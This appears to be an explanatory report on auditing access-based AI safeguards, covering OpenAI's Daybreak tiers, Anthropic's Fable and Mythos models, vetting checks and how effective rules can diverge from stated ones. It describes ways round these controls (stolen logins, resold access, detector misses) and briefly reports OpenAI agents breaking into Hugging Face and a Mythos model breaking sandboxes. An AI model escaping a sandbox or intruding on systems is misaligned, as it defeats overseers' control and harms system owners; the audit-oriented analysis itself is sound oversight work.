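# Auditing access-based safeguards: how to verify which usage rules apply to which users of an AI model

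## What are access-based safeguards, and what would an audit of them have to show?

An access-based safeguard limits who may use a capability of an AI model without removing the capability from the model. AI developers use these safeguards for capabilities that help both attackers and defenders, especially in cybersecurity. They sort users into tiers, and everyone in a tier has the same access and is subject to the same rules. The general public gets a guarded version of a model, while users the developer has checked get the same model, or a closely related one, with some protections relaxed. OpenAI's Daybreak programme works this way. Anthropic likewise offers Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of defenders.

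An access-based safeguard fails if the wrong people enter the tier for vetted users, or if the developer's systems apply that tier's rules to an ordinary account, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Outsiders can't see who is in the tier or how the systems match requests to rules, so they have to take the developer's word or rely on someone who can check it.

### The dual-use problem

Access-based safeguards sort users because people can send the same request for different purposes. In OpenAI's example, "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to patch the flaws or from an intruder who wants to exploit them. The same answer would help both, since defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, as OpenAI has also acknowledged. A rule that looks only at the text must treat both people alike, so it either refuses the programmer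 or helps the intruder.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, makes the same point with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and someone who wants to build a weapon could use it. Wybitul calls refusing a legitimate request an over-refusal and answering a harmful one an under-refusal. Under-refusals add up, because an attacker whose direct request would be refused can split it into questions that each look harmless and then combine the answers. Making the model harder to trick does not prevent this, because none of the questions involves a trick.

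### What a developer can adjust

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's supervision and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Developers of models with safeguards therefore keep the weights on servers they control and let users send requests to those servers.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, by showing it examples of good refusals or by rewarding them. Its effect is fairly shallow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites research that found most of the effect came from changes to the first few word-pieces of an answer. The paper also describes many working jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer despite its training.

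A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Some developers use it for fallback, sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Because the classifier is separate from the model, a developer can tune it differently for different users without retraining anything. In an earlier version of its cyber programme, OpenAI reduced classifier-based refusals for vetted defenders doing work such as malware analysis, but continued to block credential theft for everyone.

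Finally, the usage policy tells users what they may do. It does not prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the developer grounds to close an account. Policies, contracts and documentation make up a tier's stated rules, while its effective rules are the safeguards that run on a given user's request. Auditing is difficult in large part because the stated and effective rules may differ.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) distinguishes safeguards that restrict the use of a capability from those that remove it from the model or prevent the model from acquiring it. Access-based safeguards are the first kind, so a person who gets past one can use the full capability.

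### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the idea before the current programmes existed. It set out a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it private, in which the developer hosts the model in the cloud and lets people use it without giving them a copy. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. Some use controls are procedural, such as vetting applicants, and Shevlane already mentioned tiered access for different types of actors. His main example was GPT-3, for which OpenAI approved users and divided applications into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed and those it judged case by case. The developer can monitor how people use a hosted model and withdraw a capability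 that turns out to be dangerous, which it cannot do with a copy on someone else's computer. The obvious objection is that this gives a great deal of power to companies with a commercial interest in selling access. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets what access, but this only works if someone outside the company can check whether it follows them.

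### Deciding by user as well as by request

In Wybitul's proposal, developers and subject experts sort sensitive material into categories and attach a credential to each. In his biology example, basic knowledge stays open to all, protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. When an answer falls into a restricted category, the system checks whether the user holds the required credential. Current systems instead infer a user's purpose from what the user types, and anyone can claim to work in a hospital. A certificate from a third party is harder to fake.

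The argument is stronger for over-refusals than for under-refusals. If a developer asks for credentials only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users lose nothing and can gain access. Reducing under-refusals means requiring credentials for material that is now open, which inconveniences everyone who asks for it. Wybitul estimates that even a crude check on all questions about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Ordinary programming involves security far more often than that, so an equally crude check there would presumably affect many more people.

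Wybitul says that safety need not suffer, because developers can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. This depends on developers actually making it that strict. If they don't, an attacker who obtains the credential can get material that a blanket refusal would have withheld, so the access tier makes things worse than having no tier would.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how a developer would first review users and then configure their access. The review needs a policy on which uses qualify, a statement of intended use from the applicant, and an identity check modelled on banks' know-your-customer rules, with government ID and searches of terrorist lists. The developer continues to review accounts after approval, since a jump in volume or a change in ownership may mean that someone else is now using the account. The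 paper gives two ways to configure access. In one, everybody uses a model that has the dangerous capability, and a permission check starts when a detector notices an attempt to use that capability. In the other, unvetted users get a model that lacks the capability, while vetted users reach the model that has it through a separate, secured connection.

These designs fail in different ways, so an auditor would have to look for different evidence for each. With the permission check, an unvetted user can reach X whenever the detector misses a request for it. With separate models, a missed request doesn't expose X, provided that X is really gone from Model[no-X], but anyone with a stolen login to the secured connection can reach everything behind it.

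Some systems instead infer traits such as the user's occupation or risk level from the conversation and adapt their answers, an approach that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as prevalent. The user controls the text behind these inferences, so they have the weakness that Wybitul identified, and a wrong inference can harm an innocent user. Verified identity has its own drawbacks. It ties real names to requests, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and it can exclude researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate. But it leaves a decision on file that an auditor can compare with the applicant's documents.

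Tiers can also be justified by defenders' needs. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out three increasingly strict approaches: promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default, except for a few defenders. It argues against denying everyone because determined adversaries can use open models, steal a model or build their own, leaving only defenders without the tool.

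Early evidence of the benefits to defenders is encouraging. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not change. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because Chinese and Russian firms may differ from American ones in other ways that affect disclosure. The study measures defenders' gains and cannot establish that only defenders had the model, because an intruder who used it quietly might leave no trace in public disclosure records.

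### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluation and verification, although people use "audit" for almost any outside look at an AI system. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses properties of models, systems or the organisations that run them. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard.

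With access tiers, counting how often a model refuses to write attack code is evaluation, while confirming that a particular account held an approval on the day it used the relaxed safeguards is verification. Auditors would combine many such checks into a conclusion about the whole arrangement and state how much of that conclusion depends on trusting the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues grade this reliance in assurance levels. They also warn against abstraction errors, where someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system. This error is easy to make with tiers because, as they note, developers may give systems with fewer guardrails only to certain customers, which limits what anyone can learn from testing public products.

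A genuine outside investigation can also fall well short of an audit. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. The researchers worked on seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the primary model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

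### The four claims

A developer that relies on tiers in effect makes four claims. Each could be false while the other three are true, as the invented examples show.

1. The stated rules are complete. A developer's documents cover its chat product and its programming interface, but nobody has written down which rules apply in a new coding tool that it has just released.
2. Admission, the process of checking users and placing them in a tier, is correct. A criminal group gets in with the papers of a real security firm, and every request it sends then receives exactly the treatment that the tier's rules prescribe.
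3. Enforcement is correct, meaning that the effective rules match the stated rules for each user. After a software update, the system reads a blank setting as permission and relaxes the safeguards for ordinary accounts.
4. No other route leads to the less restricted model. A properly vetted company builds its access into a product and sells that product, against its contract, to customers whom nobody has vetted.

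The fourth example is the hardest for the developer to see, because every request comes from a valid account and gets the right rules for that account. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell, proxy or embed their access, but this is only a stated rule, and an auditor still has to find out whether anyone breaks it. Someone with stolen weights could run the model without using the developer's servers at all.

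An audit should also count errors that wrongly restrict users. Admission fails if a hospital's security team meets the conditions but is turned away, and enforcement fails if a vetted user keeps being blocked by safeguards meant for the public. These errors are less alarming than wrongly granting access, but they bring back the over-refusals that the tiers were supposed to prevent.

### Why one test settles none of them

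Suppose a tester opens an ordinary account and sends a thousand requests for attack code, and the model refuses nearly all of them. The tester has learned something about the rules actually applied to those requests from that account at that time. The tester still doesn't know whether the documents omit a tier or who belongs to the vetted one. Enforcement requires the right rules to apply to the right users across the whole system, and the tester has checked only one account with one kind of request. The test also didn't cover other routes to the model.

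Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports figures from an internal OpenAI evaluation that show how little can be inferred from one point about the next. The requests involved advanced offensive tasks such as chaining exploits together.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue (the lower vetted tier) | 2% |
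| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red (the higher vetted tier) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

A test of the public configuration would not have revealed the 95% figure. Daybreak Blue relaxes refusals on defensive work, but these requests did not sample that work. The public tier and Blue therefore differ by only half a percentage point in the table, and a tester who compared only those two might wrongly conclude that they follow the same rules. The figures also don't isolate the effect of access, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specially for security work.

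More tests would help, up to a point. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks a hidden property, because a model that conceals the property during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. Seth and Sankarapu call assurance fragile when outsiders cannot reproduce the check or when the evidence does not support the conclusion. The claim that users have no other route to a restricted capability is also a claim of absence, so correct refusals on the official route cannot establish it, however many there are. To find hidden objectives, Seth and Sankarapu recommend examining the model's internal workings, but that would not help here, because nothing inside the model records that a customer has resold a login. An auditor would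 have to look for that in account records, contracts and logs.

The evidence an audit needs therefore depends on the claim being tested. Goyal and colleagues found something similar in simulated audits. More queries and computing power helped more than access to a classifier's internals when estimating whether it treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive, however, for detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Both experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a commercial system.

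Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it. For example, OpenAI's documentation says that when an approved project's request left out the Daybreak setting, earlier models applied the highest tier available to the project, but models from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards apply standard safeguards. A tester who sent the same request to an old model and a new one could therefore get an answer from the first and a refusal from the second, even though OpenAI had enforced its stated rules correctly both times.

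## How does a developer give different users of one model different rules?

A developer can put a rule in the model's weights, in the software around the model, or in the contract with the user. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers differ in all three places. Anthropic gives Fable and Mythos users the same weights and varies the software and the contract.

### Weights, system and contract

A developer can put a rule in the weights by training a variant of the model to refuse more or fewer requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced such a variant, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI started from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, and trained it to do better at specialised security tasks, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities, and to refuse fewer dual-use requests. Anyone who can use the variant benefits from that training, so OpenAI limits access to it. OpenAI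 can change what the variant itself refuses only by retraining it.

Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI access tier, began as a rule in the system around the model. OpenAI screens ordinary users' cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it announced that Blue access removes those guardrails. Blue users still get the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's developer page for the tier, *Daybreak Blue*, lists as its model.

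The contract covers facts the developer can't verify from a request. If a user asks a model to attack a server, nothing in the request proves that the server's owner agreed. OpenAI therefore requires Daybreak users to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and to use their access only for internal work. A user who breaks these terms gets the same answers as one who follows them, until OpenAI notices and intervenes.

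One example OpenAI published separates the effect of the model's weights from that of the system around it. The prompt asked for a tool that bypasses the permission prompts of Keychain, where macOS stores passwords, and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused under both standard safeguards and Daybreak Blue, so its training alone was enough to stop the request. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. Switching off a classifier does little for requests that the model refuses anyway, which helps to explain why Blue hardly raised the completion rate in OpenAI's evaluation of advanced offensive requests.

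The places where a developer puts these rules can overlap. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, to adjust what it refuses, so that it turns down more dual-use requests from users OpenAI flags as potentially high risk. That rule is in the weights but still varies by user. OpenAI has also moved part of a contract term into the weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained its newest security model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help prevent the model from acting on systems outside that scope, but it can't help when the user had no right to set the scope.

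### From Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company had trained this model to refuse clearly malicious requests and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It expected both safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work while it calibrated them, and the programme was meant to reduce those interruptions for vetted users. Teams that needed an even more capable or permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited data theft, malware and unauthorised testing for all users.

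By June OpenAI had settled on three levels of access. The public used GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders used the same model with what OpenAI called more precise safeguards, for work such as malware analysis. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for offensive work, including penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. At this stage OpenAI told customers to reserve an organisation or workspace for internal security work and to run their customer-facing products elsewhere.

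In the August expansion, OpenAI renamed the vetted tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue offered general-purpose models with safeguards suited to defensive work, and Red offered the specially trained security models. Because the tiers now had names separate from the models' names, OpenAI could decide for each new model how far each tier's privileges would extend to it.

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, but before releasing Astra it concluded that it could not rule out the next level, Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not make all of Astra's cybersecurity capabilities equally accessible. Blue approval had been enough to relax the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it generally left Astra's in place, probably because of Astra's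 higher rating.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, also with a Critical rating. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of Red customers and on the same day opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to every Red customer over the following weeks, but at the end of November its help page still required separate approval for the model. Red tier membership alone therefore no longer determined which models a customer could use.

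The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint has some merit, since Blue approval alone does not change the limits on OpenAI's more recent general-purpose models.

### Which safeguards apply to which model

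OpenAI sets out the current rules on a help page. In simplified form, the version of 30 November 2026 gives the following:

| Model | No approval, or Daybreak off | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Standard, with an exception | Reduced refusals |
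| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Standard | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for customers who already had access |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

The exception in the second row applies to people who have Blue access inside an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red. They get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models, while an independent researcher with Blue access gets standard safeguards on the same models. The exception does not apply to GPT-6.2, where users need Red access rather than Blue to get fewer refusals.

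OpenAI uses the phrase "reduced refusals" for both Blue and Red on the general-purpose models, so a customer can't tell from the table whether Red relaxes GPT-6 Sol any further than Blue does. In August, OpenAI wrote that Blue removes the system-level guardrails, but on its help page it promises more precise safeguards and warns that some will still apply. An auditor would have to ask OpenAI which description of Blue it wants to be held to before checking whether the system matches.

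Approved access doesn't take effect until someone turns it on, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how companies do this. For ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a workspace owner grants access to chosen roles or groups. For the programming interface (API), an owner of the organisation enables a tier for a specific project, which can't be the organisation's default project. Enabling the tier by project lets a company keep its security work and its customer-facing products in one organisation, which OpenAI had advised against in June. A user who signs in to Codex with a ChatGPT account must also turn on a Daybreak switch, which is off by default.

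Programmers make the corresponding choice in each request by setting `access_programs.cyber` to `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. This selects the safeguards but not the model, so a programmer who chooses Red must still name GPT-5.6-Cyber to use it. The default when the setting is missing depends on the model, and it changed with GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI reduces refusals for Terra only through the newer Responses API, and requests through the older Chat Completions API always get standard safeguards.

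Earlier, customers could select a tier through an alias, a name that stands in for a model. OpenAI listed `gpt-daybreak-blue` as an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol and `gpt-daybreak-red` as one for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* describes another, `gpt-daybreak-red-latest`, which stands for the company's most advanced security models and pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber by default. When OpenAI points an alias at a newer model, a customer's unchanged program starts using different weights, so an auditor could not determine from the alias alone which model answered. On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, the Blue model's identifier includes the tier's name, and OpenAI still requires customers there to enrol in Daybreak.

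### Anthropic's two names for one model

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the classifiers on Fable screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered it, and Anthropic informed the user. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions across all users involved any fallback to Opus, but security testers and biologists presumably saw a far higher rate.

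The name Mythos 5 covered two sets of rules. Members of Project Glasswing received the model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biology researchers but leave the cyber safeguards on. The launch announcement called the biologists' version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. An auditor who knows only that a user has Mythos 5 can't tell which classifiers should be running.

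Fallback can subject a single request to two sets of rules, because Opus has its own safeguards. In July, Anthropic described two categories of use that it blocked on its Opus and Sonnet models. One was prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, which users could not unlock through an ordinary application for vetted access. The other was high-risk dual use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. A request for an exploit could therefore move from Fable to Opus and be blocked there.

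In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos that limits its output. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly and much lower when they can receive only a particular product, such as a patch. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, applies this idea. An enterprise customer selects a code repository, Mythos searches it, and the customer gets a list of flaws with suggested fixes. If the customer then opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to make a repair, only the organisation's usual models are available, so the same employee's access to Mythos depends on the tool. The argument seems right about requests for exploits, since the customer has nowhere to type one. It is weaker for the findings, because a list of flaws would also help someone who scanned another company's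 code.

Version 5.1, released in September, changed the rules for the public. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Fable users may now look for software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still redirects penetration testing, exploit development and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic still sends flagged cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, but now sends flagged biology tasks to the newer Opus 5. It told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of this drop comes from allowing vulnerability searches that Anthropic used to redirect, so the figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifiers became. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* presents the change as a response to developers' complaints about the interruptions.

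Anthropic also divided its vetted cyber users into three tiers. Until October its Cyber Verification Program had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the new tiers, which also cover Mythos from version 5.1 onwards:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
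| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Access normally covers internal use only. A firm that serves customers needs additional approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model. The separate Life Sciences Verification Program adjusts the safeguards for biology research and leaves the others on.

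How users get the special access depends on the customer's plan. On a Team plan, every user gets it automatically. An Enterprise administrator assigns it to a role, and an API customer's administrator assigns it to a workspace other than the default one. For the two upper tiers, Anthropic counts everyone with access toward a limit, including every administrator of the organisation. If an API customer exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down, so adding one user can remove permissions from existing testers.

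The 5.2 versions kept this structure when they arrived on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable still hands penetration testing and exploit generation to Opus 4.8 and most biology research to Opus 5. Anthropic measured about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the cybersecurity reduction compounds with the earlier 60% one, Fable users now meet about a sixth as many cyber interventions as they did before September. This estimate is rough because Anthropic took the second measurement across more products than the first. Still, the public tier has changed considerably in a few months while keeping the name Fable.

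The model should behave the same under either name, Fable or Mythos, on subjects the safeguards don't cover. The benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* are consistent with this. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

### Effective rules as a function

The tier alone does not determine the safeguards on a request. For both companies, the effective rules E are better written as a function of seven inputs:

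E = f(user, organisation, project, model, product surface, request setting, date)

The user matters because an administrator may have given access to one employee and not another, or the developer may have flagged an account as risky. The organisation holds the approval, and the project (or workspace) is the part of the organisation where an administrator has turned it on. The product surface is where the request comes from, such as Codex, Chat Completions or Claude Security. The request setting includes the API field and the switch in Codex. The text of the request is not an input because f selects the rules that are then applied to the text.

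The date belongs in the list because the developer can change f while everything else stays the same. A government can also force a change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that in June the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide, and lifted the controls 19 days later. Anthropic then restored Fable to users globally, but at first restored Mythos only to a set of US organisations. A calendar date is sometimes too coarse. OpenAI tells customers to allow about 10 minutes for a change to workspace access to take effect and about 15 for a change to an API project, so an auditor who tests right after a change may see the old rules.

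Three OpenAI models show how the inputs combine. A user gets reduced refusals only if the organisation's approval, the access that an administrator has enabled and the choice made for the request are all high enough:

| Model | Organisation's approval | Access enabled for the user or project | Choice for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Blue or Red | Blue or Red | Blue or Red |
| GPT-6 Astra | Red | Blue or Red | Blue or Red |
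| GPT-6.2 Astra | Red | Red | Red |

If any condition fails, the user gets standard safeguards. This design is cautious because forgetting a switch leaves the user with too few permissions rather than too many. By contrast, the older models that applied the highest available tier when a programmer left out the setting could give users too many.

The function also makes the four claims more precise. Let g be the stated rules, written as a function of the same seven inputs. The stated rules are complete if g gives an answer for every combination that can occur, and enforcement is correct if f and g always agree. Admission is correct if the people and organisations whose approvals are used in f deserve them. The claim about other routes concerns people who never appear in f, such as a customer who sends requests through someone else's account.

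Checking every combination of model, approval and API setting is a lot of work. OpenAI's table lists twelve models. An organisation can have no approval, Blue approval or Red approval, and a programmer can leave out the API setting or give it one of three values. That makes 12 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations for one part of the API on one day, before counting users and projects. Many of them lead to the same safeguards and some are impossible, but an auditor who tests only a sample has to decide which ones to try.

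### One request from four users

Suppose four people sign in to Codex with ChatGPT accounts on the same day and send the same request, asking the model to run a penetration test on a test server they are authorised to attack and to write a working exploit for any flaw it finds. The results follow from OpenAI's help page.

| User | Organisation's approval | Access enabled for the user | Daybreak switch | Safeguards on GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
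|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a member of the public | None | None | None | Standard | Standard |
| Ben, an independent researcher | Blue, as an individual | Blue | On | Standard | Standard |
| Chloe, who works at a bank | Red | Blue | On | Reduced | Standard |
| Dev, Chloe's colleague | Red | Red | Off | Standard | Standard |

All four users would be getting the correct safeguards. Ben and Chloe both have Blue access and have turned it on, but only Chloe gets reduced refusals on Astra, because OpenAI approved her employer for Red. Dev has the highest access of the four but gets the same safeguards as Ana because his switch is off. If he turns it on, he gets reduced refusals on both models.

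An auditor working from OpenAI's onboarding guide would record Chloe's reduced refusals as a failure of enforcement. The guide states that Astra keeps standard safeguards with Blue and does not mention the exception that applies to her, which is described on OpenAI's help page. The two documents also differ on people who sign in to Codex with an API key. According to the help page, these users get a Daybreak switch from a certain software version onwards, but according to the guide, they have no separate Daybreak interface.

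Even so, Chloe may not get her exploit. OpenAI gave penetration testing of live systems as an example of work that GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses after the system-level guardrails are removed, and Astra's training may lead it to refuse parts of her request too. The contract applies separately. If Chloe worked for a security firm and the server belonged to a paying client, all seven inputs could stay the same, and so would her safeguards. But she might be breaking the terms even with the client's permission, because the onboarding guide doesn't count security services a company offers to others as internal use.

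Anthropic's safeguards would divide users differently for the same request. Fable 5.2 would route it to Opus 4.8. A user with Defense Access could send it to Mythos 5.2, but that tier doesn't cover penetration testing, so the classifiers should block it. Red Team Access does cover the request. A biologist in the Life Sciences Verification Program also uses Mythos, but the cyber safeguards should still apply.

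## How are users admitted to a tier, and how do others get in?

OpenAI and Anthropic usually admit people in two stages. The developer approves an individual or an organisation, and an approved organisation's administrators then choose which employees get access. Some people reach a less restricted model without either stage, for example by using someone else's login or by buying a security product that runs on the model.

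### Individual applicants

An independent researcher who wants Daybreak Blue has to secure their account before OpenAI will check their identity. As OpenAI describes the process, the applicant needs a paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. The applicant then registers at least two other ways to sign in, including a hardware security key, a small device that stores a secret its owner can't copy. OpenAI then checks the applicant's identity and turns down anyone under 18. Completing all these steps doesn't guarantee approval.

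A passkey (a credential that replaces a password) doesn't meet OpenAI's key requirement if the user saves it on a phone or in a password manager. When the user registers a key, OpenAI also checks signed information from the device about which model of key it is, so it can reject models that don't meet its standard.

Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, the lowest of its three cyber tiers. It asks applicants for a government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of their security work. It aims to decide within two days.

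### Organisations

For a company, an administrator submits the Daybreak application. Persona, an identity-verification firm, then emails the company's contact to carry out a Know Your Business check, the corporate version of know-your-customer. OpenAI then reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable, and tells it which tier it may use. OpenAI considers the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about that last criterion, so an auditor would struggle to show that a decision based on it was wrong.

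In April 2026, Anthropic had a single form, *Cyber Use Case*, to which it directed people whose legitimate security work Claude had blocked. Anthropic now asks for different evidence depending on the tier and the applicant. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. A company's in-house red team must name its leader and show that the company has a real security programme.

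Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An auditor could also look up the same registry entry later.

For Project Glasswing, Anthropic looked for organisations whose compromise would do the most damage, rather than asking which applicants were qualified. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the programme began with nearly 50 partners and that Anthropic then invited another 150 organisations, which had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

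Admission to one model can also carry over to the next. Hawley reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Mythos 5 went first to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. An auditor would therefore want to know whether anyone reconsidered those approvals when the model became more capable.

### What the checks can't establish

Each check answers a narrow question about the applicant or the account.

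| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID and selfie | The applicant is the person on the document | What the applicant wants to do |
| Business registration | The organisation exists | Whether it does the work it describes |
| Accreditation or certificate | The firm or tester has recognised skills | Whether they will use them lawfully |
| Hardware key | The person signing in has the registered device | Whether that person is the approved user |
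| Single sign-on, where employees log in through their employer's system | The employer recognises the login | Who is using it |
| Approved network addresses | The request came through the customer's network | Who on that network sent it |
| Legal declaration | The applicant made a promise | Whether the applicant keeps it |

OpenAI requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red. By default, it also requires API requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved network addresses. This makes it harder to misuse a stolen API key, the string of characters that a program uses to identify its account, because the thief would also have to send requests through the customer's network.

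None of this establishes intent. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* comes closest by requiring a research purpose consistent with the mission of the applicant's institution. Reviewers can use that rule to catch an implausible story, but a dishonest employee of a vaccine laboratory could easily supply a plausible one.

Authorisation to test a particular system is a separate problem because it changes from job to job. A firm with ten clients needs permission from each, but the developer may admit the firm only once. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. From this confirmation, a reviewer can learn that the team has an approval procedure, but not whether it had permission to attack a particular server.

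Legal declarations mostly help after something has gone wrong, because a false declaration gives the developer grounds to remove the user. Wybitul similarly expects ordinary identity checks mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. He says they cost less than $2 per user.

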